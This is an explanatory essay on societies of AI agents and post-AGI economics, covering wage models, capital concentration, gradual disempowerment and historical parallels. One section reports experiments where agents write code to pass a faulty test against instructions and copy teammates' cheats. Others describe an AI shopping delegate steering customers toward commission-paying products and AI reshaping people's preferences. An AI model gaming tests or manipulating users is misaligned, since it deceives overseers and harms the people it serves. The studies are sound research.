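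Copying AI agents can dilute welfare payments, just as it can dilute votes. A fund of $1 billion can give $10,000 each to 100,000 people, but if a million copies also qualify, each recipient gets about $909. Bostrom and Shulman expect a universal safety net to need limits on digital reproduction almost immediately, whereas Malthus worried that human populations would outgrow their resources over generations.

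The copies might also have a strong moral claim to resources. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than a human can. They argue that if the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy was scarce. Designers might also create minds with much more intense pleasures, or with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting somebody to press a red button once.

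*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument does not distinguish between one mind with an unusually strong claim and many minds whose ordinary claims add up. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying would stop ordinary claims from adding up but would do nothing about a single mind with an unusually strong claim.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* makes the more basic criticism that Bostrom and Shulman's propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It likens them to an update of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which its basic categories no longer apply. Copying and merging do make it hard to say what counts as one person. But human voters will have to make the first rules, and they can only start from the categories they have.

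### Agreement without a leader

Experiments on today's AI agents can test a small part of this. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, asked whether language models could settle on a convention with nobody in charge. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of one model at random. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. Groups built from three of the four models agreed on a single letter by round 15, while groups of the oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

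Some letters won far more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 56 per cent by the third. Agents that failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like these grew as agents met others that already favoured M.

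Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The experiment used meaningless letters, random pairs and groups of identical models, so it may not predict how groups of different models would settle anything important.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might only be repeating research they had read. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and said the best move after a success is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models Barrie and Törnberg questioned thought they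 were playing a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to its first success, the group would have been left with several rival letters. Some Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned a letter they had all agreed on, which no familiar account of the game would lead them to do. The reply is convincing about which convention wins, but the habit of repeating what worked could easily have come from human writing.

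Group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify or override a model's bias, or create a new one, and that above a critical group size, equations can predict the result. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that, in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed stable or grew slightly as group size increased. Larger populations of copies may therefore be no better than small ones at resisting a bad consensus.

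### Moltbook

Much bigger populations exist. A well-known 2023 simulation had 25 agents living in a virtual town, and researchers have since proposed platforms for thousands or even millions, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that none of these is yet a real society of agents. They say a society would need shared rules, a large population with lasting interactions, and agents that make their own decisions and have objectives they can pursue against one another. For example, one simulation of 10,000 agents produced political polarisation, but its agents had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules.

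Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, looked like the best candidate for a society of AI agents. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion about crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the site when it had about 2.6 million registered agents and found little that resembled a society. The average topic of conversation soon stabilised, but individual agents hardly changed in response to votes or replies, and no lasting leaders appeared. Li, Li and Zhou attribute this to the lack of a shared memory. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites partly conflicting work, in which agents moved towards the kinds of post that got upvotes and drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data.

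People were behind much of the drama. The site claimed 1.5 million agents at the time, but security researchers found that these belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The site's agents normally activate at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect test, since a faulty computer can also make an agent post irregularly, but the result weakens any conclusion about what millions of AIs do when left to themselves, including the finding that they don't form a society.

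### How cheating spread

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, controlled what each agent saw much more tightly. The 17 experiments used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

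Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but in teams 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once an agent could see that a teammate had cheated and had the code accepted, the figure rose to 94 per cent.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid's main explanation is that agents, like people, treat accepted behaviour as permitted. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that the agents could see working code in the record for a test that honest work could never pass. That would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

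Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Imitation may not explain the whole difference, because in a separate experiment 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and no one cheat.

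The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The networks used only one model, though, and models differed a good deal in the other experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

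### Borrowed institutions

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules of exchange in an agent economy, with the same agents and payoffs, altered outcomes by amounts comparable to large differences between families of models. A government might therefore be able to steer an agent economy through its market rules even if it had no say over the models. It would need to watch for familiar abuses such as collusion. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which competing agents divided up a market among themselves without instructions to do so.

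Most of these groups have organised themselves in human ways, partly because researchers gave them human institutions. *A Society of Researchers* goes furthest, proposing that AI scientists should have laboratories, peer review and conferences. The clearest novelty so far is the collective bias that Flint Ashery and colleagues found. It differed from model to model, and they think it may be specific to language models.

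These experiments also leave out most of what makes software minds unusual. The agents in Vaid's networks were copies of one model, but they learned from one another by reading, as human colleagues would. They could not merge, average what they had learned or change speed. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing agents on a game so new that no model could have read about it. To find out whether copyable minds would invent new institutions, researchers would also have to let the agents merge, average their learning and change speed, and see whether they still formed anything like a firm.

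## What economic models say about human work and income

A person who does the same job as an AI worker competes with the cost of running one more copy of it. Economists disagree about how far this would push down human wages, but they mostly agree that people would still gain something by trading with the machines.

### Gaining from trade on four cents an hour

The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can check 1,000 contracts or translate 100 pages in an hour, while a human translator can check 2 contracts or translate 4 pages. In the time it takes to translate one page, the AI system could check ten contracts, while the translator could check only half of one. She therefore has a comparative advantage in translation, although she is 25 times slower at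 it, and both sides gain if she translates a page in exchange for the checking of anything between half a contract and ten.

Now suppose anyone can rent the AI system for $1 an hour. It translates a page for one cent, so nobody will pay the translator more than that. At four pages an hour, she earns at most four cents. That buys 40 contract checks, twenty times as many as she could do herself in an hour. She gains a great deal from trade, but she still can't live on her wage. If the AI system cost $1,000 an hour, she could earn $40 an hour.

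*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that an AI working on a simple job can't spend the same hour on a more valuable one, so its owner should leave the simple job to people. This argument holds while AI time is scarce and expensive. One reader objected that robots might cost a twentieth as much as people, and that companies that refused to use them would go out of business.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is consistent with wages too low to buy food. There is always some job for a person who will accept any pay, however low. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still work in entertainment but have far less work than before the car. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* replies that, historically, new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines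 took over old ones. However, those machines could do only some kinds of work, and AGI by definition could also do the new tasks.

### What it costs to replace an hour

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) generalizes the translator's problem. He assumes that some finite amount of computing, including the energy and machinery needed for physical work, can do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or delivering goods. He calls other work *supplementary*, such as hospitality, design and possibly academic economics.

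Ricardo's principle might seem to call for a clean division, with computers doing some essential jobs and people doing the rest. But computing grows and the number of people doesn't, so the human jobs would soon hold everything up. Computers therefore end up doing part of every essential job. For each kind of work, Restrepo writes

X = L + Q/α,

where X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is computing, and α is the computing needed to replace one hour of a person's time. An hour of human work frees α units of computing for other uses. If each unit adds A to the economy's output, the wage for that hour is

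w = A · α.

Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of computing, and each unit would add 20 cents to output elsewhere. The computing is then worth $10, so a bookkeeper earns $10 an hour. If the wage were $11, an employer would use a computer instead, and if an employer offered $9, a rival would hire the bookkeeper away. People may still do all of some kinds of supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

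Restrepo assumes that α eventually stops falling. Until then, better software lowers the ceiling. If the cost of replacing an hour of human work fell to a quarter of its level each year, the pace that Genewein and colleagues expect for AI tasks, a $10 ceiling would drop to about one cent in five years. Strong demand for computing could slow this decline by keeping the price of computing up.

Labour's share of income shrinks in any case, because people's contribution stays fixed while computing grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. Computing would have to grow about eight-millionfold, or 23 doublings, before people's share of the combined total fell to 1 per cent. This comparison is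 only a rough guide, since software might do the same work as a brain with far fewer operations.

Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be higher than before AGI. He imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before. If that raised total output, it would already have happened in a competitive economy, so these workers must be contributing at least as much where they are. The argument covers only the sum of all wages, and an individual worker, such as a bookkeeper, could still lose nearly all their wages. Workers who are the last people able to do some essential task earn a premium, which a software breakthrough can suddenly end.

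### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to full automation. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks complement one another.

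Automation then pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, and down by crowding people into fewer of them. In one of the paper's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital (machines, buildings and computers) as labour. Wages climb to nearly seven times their starting level by the time machines can do about four-fifths of tasks. They then fall by about 85 per cent, back to where they started, by the time machines can do ten elevenths. Beyond that point there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people must do work that machines can also do, for no more than a machine would cost. More investment postpones the fall. With a hundred times as much capital as labour, wages would not finish falling until machines could do 99 per cent of tasks.

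Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

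Output grows by about 2 per cent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 per cent a year in the AGI scenarios. The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the table shows how the model behaves and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

A government could keep wages rising by holding back automation. In the 20-year scenario, wages would do best if it stepped in after year 14, but the country would eventually lose almost all of its potential output. By then, it would surely be better to let the machines work and pay people from the proceeds.

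Automating research gives a more hopeful result, because better technology raises the value of everyone's work, including that of people who compete directly with machines. In Restrepo's version, if computing grew by 20 per cent a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (his β equal to 2), wages would grow by about 10 per cent a year, doubling roughly every seven years. Output would grow by about 30 per cent a year, so labour's share of income would approach zero.

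Smaller shifts of this kind have already happened. Kausik (2026) estimates that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries studied.

### How land could push wages below subsistence

The more hopeful results depend on machines and computing multiplying freely. Land does not multiply, and Barnett builds his case for very low wages on that. He uses a standard formula for output,

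Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ,

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If AI can replace people in every job, each new AI worker adds to L. Take exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A hundredfold increase in labour alone would cut wages to 16 per cent of their former level. If capital also grew a hundredfold, they would fall only to 63 per cent, and the shortage of land would explain the whole decline.

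Barnett thinks the first kind of squeeze could come soon because computing capacity, unlike railway capacity, doubles every few years. He also thinks better technology could outweigh it for many years. But technology must eventually stop improving, because even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a floor under wages by reducing the number of workers. With AI workers, the floor would be the cost of their energy, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

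The physical limits are a good argument about the distant future but give little support to the 20-year estimate. With the exponents above and no technical progress, labour and capital would have to grow about ten-trillionfold together to cut wages by 95 per cent. Wages would fall faster if machines were a poor substitute for land, or if scarcity discouraged investment. Korinek and Suh find that when a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines do.

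In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell (2025) argues that theory alone can't settle whether wages would rise or fall. Contrary to a common worry, he says, people could still earn a good wage even if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour that produced so much would be expensive. This holds if doubling all the workers and machines doubles output, but it fails if they compete for limited land and energy. Wages could also fall if investors moved their money from tools for people to machines that work alone.

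Scarce land also weakens Restrepo's argument about total wages, since his zone without AGI would have to outbid the AI economy for fields and power. He accepts this but says the combined income from labour and land would still rise. A farmer who owned her fields might make up for lost wages with higher income from the land, but a tenant farmer would lose wages and have no land income to replace them.

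### Work that people want people to do

Some customers may want a human being however good the machines are. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, discusses the "relational sector", services in which the person is part of what the customer pays for, as something that might stay scarce. Restrepo's ceiling would not apply there, because no amount of computing could replace that person.

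Demand of this kind could support high wages while taking only a small share of income. If world output, now about $110 trillion a year, grew a hundredfold and people spent 3 per cent of it on one another's services, they would spend $330 trillion a year, or $82,500 for each of four billion workers. The money probably wouldn't be spread evenly. A few musicians might earn most of what listeners spent on live music. If only a few people owned the machines, everyone else's wages would depend on the owners' tastes.

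Restrepo doubts that people strongly prefer human workers. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, which societies might reserve for people. They suggest that it would become hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and that a robot priest might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human. A law reserving a job for people would last only as long as voters or rulers wanted it to.

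### Who would own the machines

Most income in these models goes to the owners of capital. The economist Thomas Piketty holds that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until wars or other shocks interrupt the process. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published by Trammell and Patel in December 2025, argues that he was wrong about the past but would be right about a future like this. Trammell and Patel think that a shortage of labour used to correct the concentration. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that work without people would end that correction. If some important work still needed people, the correction would survive, and labour's share of income might even increase.

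Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest recorded figure for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that the coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 after full automation. Many poorer Americans have much of their wealth in cheap houses, which contribute nothing to making robots.

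The gap could then keep growing. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and two families start with equal fortunes. One reinvests half of its return and the other nine-tenths, so their fortunes grow by 10 and 18 per cent a year. After 50 years the second family is about 33 times as rich as the first, and the first cannot catch up by working harder. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have grown quickly by putting under-used labour to work with imported equipment.

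In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He thinks their argument mixes several questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Who pays matters a great deal here, because people who expect a tax on capital may save less, and in an economy that grows by accumulating capital, everyone would then bear part of the tax through slower growth. Trammell and Patel concede this and would accept the slower growth.

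### Sharing a hundredfold economy

Preventing extreme inequality is much harder than giving everyone an income. If world output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal the whole of today's output:

0.01 × 100 × $110 trillion = $110 trillion.

That is $13,750 a year at today's prices for each of 8 billion people, or $55,000 for a family of four. The economy would reach that size in about 28 years at 18 per cent annual growth, and in about 233 years at 2 per cent. If the economy had only doubled, the same payment would take half of all output.

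Governments could collect the money as a tax, or a public fund could own 1 per cent of the world's capital and pay out roughly the same amount. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues for individual ownership because owners have some power of their own, while people who rely on a promised basic income might never receive it. But owners could sell their capital and spend the proceeds, and in a world without wages they could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel think governments might have to limit how much people may spend.

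They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. People seem to care less about money they will leave behind than about money they will spend, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. The main difficulty is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 per cent return, it takes about a decade before the second country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. At a 100 per cent return, it takes a year at most. A factory that needs no workers can also be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in space.

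Land can't be moved to avoid a tax. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources, which they consider too little for a resource tax to contain inequality. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, though, 5 per cent would come to $68,750 a person each year.

That figure also shows a problem with "today's prices". Natural resources now earn about $690 a year for each person in the world. If they earned $68,750 and there was no more land than before, the average plot would cost a hundred times as much to rent. The $13,750 dividend would buy a great deal of anything machines could make cheaply, but only a fifth of the land, minerals and fuel that an average person uses now. Rents would not rise evenly, though. Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would want ordinary houses in Kansas City. New technology might also let people live well on less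 land.

All of these incomes depend on someone enforcing the claims to them. A share in a computing fund is worth nothing if courts stop recognising it, and a ruling group with a robot army could put down a revolt without popular support. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed in production. They compare keeping democracy alive after automation to going to the gym after physical jobs disappear. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because political power, unlike exercise, depends on what other people will give up. They also want ordinary people to have enough destructive power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world, and don't explain how to arrange that. Whether states would keep paying people they don't need is partly a historical question.

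### Whether prices would still measure welfare

A generous dividend helps people only if they can use it to get what is good for them. Economists have two formal reasons to expect that they can, both theorems about competitive markets. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change could help one person without hurting another. The first welfare theorem is that competitive markets produce such outcomes, under demanding conditions. The second is that a society can reach any efficient outcome it prefers by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, which is the reasoning behind paying a dividend.

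In April 2026, Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, re-examined the first theorem for an economy in which AI systems might be tools, delegates that choose for people, or beings whose own welfare counts. Tools cause no new difficulty. With a delegate, there can be a gap

D = U − W

between U, the value the delegate puts on a choice, and W, the choice's value to the person it acts for. Suppose an AI shopping assistant scores an insurance policy at 9 because the seller pays a commission, but the policy is worth only 5 to the customer. The gap is 4, and the sale still looks like an ordinary voluntary purchase. If an AI system's own welfare counts, the meaning of efficiency changes too, because an improvement for people might now hurt someone else.

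A second *Post-AGI Economies* paper (Perrier, 2026), from June, deals with redistribution. Perrier defines a superintelligent economy as one in which an AI system's abilities substantially exceed what governing institutions can check and respond to. Such a system could directly change what people want. If it persuades someone to spend $5,000 of her dividend on an artificial companion, she may be better off by her new preferences but worse off by her old ones, and the $5,000 price doesn't reflect that difference. Some rights also have no cash equivalent. For example, if no payment could make up for losing control over one's own decisions, a government can't repair that loss by raising the dividend.

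Perrier proves that versions of both theorems still hold if institutions can price, assign or govern these things, but does not estimate how often institutions would fail to do so. Dishonest brokers and manipulative advertising already violate some of the conditions. A capable AI could violate them for billions of people at once, with a message designed for each person.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes judging an economy by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, and using prices and gross domestic product only as partial signals. Spending alone can mislead. If a medical diagnosis that costs $200 today became free, measured spending would fall by $200, but the patient would be no worse off. Ruan also holds that, below certain thresholds, gains in one part of life can't make up for losses in another, so more income would not compensate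 for a collapse in health or personal freedom.

Somebody would have to choose those thresholds and decide how to weigh health against freedom or income. Prices have many faults as a measure of welfare, but they reflect choices people make for themselves, at least when nobody is manipulating them. Ruan leaves the formulas and calibration to later work, so a government could not yet use the theory to choose between a larger dividend and shorter hospital queues.

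## What history shows about people who are no longer needed

A dividend from automated industry would last only as long as a government was willing to pay it. Governments have looked after citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and some writers fear that AI will remove this reason. Many groups in the past have lost their economic or military usefulness. Some soon lost their homes and livelihoods, while others ended up better off.

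### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence without any sudden seizure of power, as economies, states and culture come to need them less. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. A factory owner has to pay workers enough that they turn up, and a ruler has to worry that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

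Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would remove each system's need for people. In the economy, firms would replace workers and then managers, so people would lose their wages and their part in deciding what to produce. Governments would get their taxes from automated firms and let AI administer the laws, so they would have less reason to listen to voters. In culture, AI would produce most of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture has survived only if it kept enough people alive and working. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members around 1840 and have almost none today. If machines did the work and wrote the sermons, an idea that harmed its human followers could spread much further.

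This could happen without anyone wanting it, because a firm or country that kept people in charge might fall behind competitors that didn't, so each would delegate a little more to AI. As people lost influence in one part of society, they would lose it faster in others. For example, an automated company could spend its profits lobbying for more automation, while the government came to rely on the company's taxes and AI-written news persuaded voters that this was sensible. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence this way even if each AI system did what its designers intended. They think it could end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

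Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the part about need into a simple model. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cared nothing for people would leave them better off than they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ,

where x is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before, θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the loss they could inflict if cooperation broke down, as a fraction of that output. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of them. If the AI could produce 95 per cent of its output alone and people could inflict a loss of 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.07, which is too little. If they could inflict a loss of 8 per cent, it is 0.13. A good deal is then possible, though an AI that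 bargained hard might still give them less. Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI improves, and does not claim to prove it.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. A government funded by oil revenue doesn't need productive citizens, so it gains little by educating them. The oil industry still employs some people, and the oil eventually runs out. Drago and Laine expect AI to have neither limitation, so they think its effect on governments would be stronger.

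Drago and Laine use Oman and Equatorial Guinea to show how much outcomes can vary. Both were autocracies, and each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones would still have this fear.

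They put more faith in good institutions. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, but the country was a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that paying taxes has much to do with political representation. He thinks people have influence because they can respond to being ignored by their rulers in ways such as striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work.

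Political scientists have tested the effect of oil on democracy many times and still disagree. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil and minerals hold democracy back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many versions of their analysis even suggested a "resource blessing".

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits. Oil-producing states then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice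 the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth per person.

O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent (2018), in *Does oil really curse democracy?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy in 127 countries between 1974 and 2012, when governments did collect the profits. They used general measures of democracy and civil liberties, whereas Andersen and Ross's simplest comparison counts changes of regime. Oil might therefore help dictators stay in power without making other countries less free. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and institutions. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

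Existing democracies seem to be safer. Masi and Ricciuti found in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that the effect of discovering oil differs between countries, and Drago and Laine report that fairly democratic countries escaped the harm. Swenson and Schmoll write in *Ballots over Barrels* that a large recent discovery has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics.

The evidence from oil is encouraging for people in democracies and discouraging for people in autocracies. It also suggests that the effect of AI will depend on who collects the income. But even the richest oil state needs human police officers, clerks and soldiers, so none has shown what happens when a government can do without people altogether.

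### Horses, weavers and crofters

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and only about 3 million by 1960. In Britain, the number of horses peaked around 1900, some seventy years after the first intercity railway opened. Railways had created more work for horses, which carried passengers and goods to and from the stations. Motor vehicles then took over that work too. Demand for a worker can therefore still collapse after machines have increased it for a long time. In Korinek and Suh's models, human wages can also rise and then collapse.

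Horses are a poor guide to what people would do if they were no longer needed, because horses owned nothing and could not organise. Their owners decided how many to breed and how many to slaughter. The number of American horses later recovered to six or seven million, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and showing them, but owners still decided how the horses lived.

British workers did better, but slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, so wages fell by about 23 per cent relative to output. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent, which reversed much of that relative loss. Other historians think that wages began to rise sooner. Wages recovered as industry needed more and more workers to run its machines. Trammell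 and Patel think robots would end this correction.

The averages don't show what happened to workers whose skills were replaced by machines. Handloom weavers' earnings fell from more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 to about 6 shillings by the early 1830s. Their numbers fell from roughly 250,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850. They petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage, but few of them could vote, and Parliament refused. Many weavers' children found work in factories, but the children of people replaced by AGI might have no new industry to go to.

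The west coast of Scotland is a closer test, because the same landlords dealt with the same tenants both when they needed them and when they no longer did. Tenants there burned seaweed to make kelp, an ingredient of soap and glass. While kelp sold for about £20 a ton, landlords lobbied for a law, passed in 1803, that made emigration more expensive. When the price collapsed in the 1820s, landlords evicted tenants to make room for sheep, and some landlords paid for the tenants' passage to Canada. The remaining tenants, called crofters, regained security without becoming useful again. They organised rent strikes, many got the vote in 1884, and they elected their own members of Parliament. In 1886 Parliament protected them from eviction.

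The Cherokee lost their land despite having a legal right to it. Cherokee soldiers helped Andrew Jackson win the Battle of Horseshoe Bend in 1814, when the United States still needed Native American allies. As president, Jackson signed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, because settlers wanted Cherokee land and had little use for Cherokee labour. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the ruling. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

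Usefulness has not reliably protected people either. Plantation owners in the American South depended on nearly four million enslaved people in 1860 and gave them no rights. Workers gain from being needed only if they can refuse to work, which slavery existed to prevent.

### Soldiers and voters

A common explanation of modern democracy is that governments gave people the vote because they needed people to fight. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote", and Sweden extended the vote to nearly all men within a decade of introducing conscription in 1901. Britain's electorate grew from about 8 million to about 21 million in 1918, after more than five million men had served in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam.

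Other cases don't fit this pattern well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Britain's 1918 law excluded women under 30, although many who had made shells and explosives were younger. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but in Mississippi fewer than 7 per cent of eligible Black residents could vote in 1964. Within three years of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the figure was close to 60 per cent. Black Mississippians got the vote through protest, sympathetic voters elsewhere and a federal government willing to enforce the law.

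The end of mass armies is a more direct test of what happens when a need disappears. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone. This suggests rights can outlast the reason for granting them. But both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so they lost only one of several reasons to keep people content.

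### People who are secure without being useful

Some groups have rights and incomes although they provide little labour and no soldiers.

Britain paid its first state pensions in 1909, to about half a million poor people over 70, and now pays them to about 13 million people. Pensions have support because pensioners vote in large numbers, most have contributed throughout their working lives, their children would otherwise have to support them, and younger voters expect to grow old. Much of this support depends on work, since current workers pay for the pensions out of their wages. If AI replaced those workers, the government would have to raise the money from whoever owned the machines.

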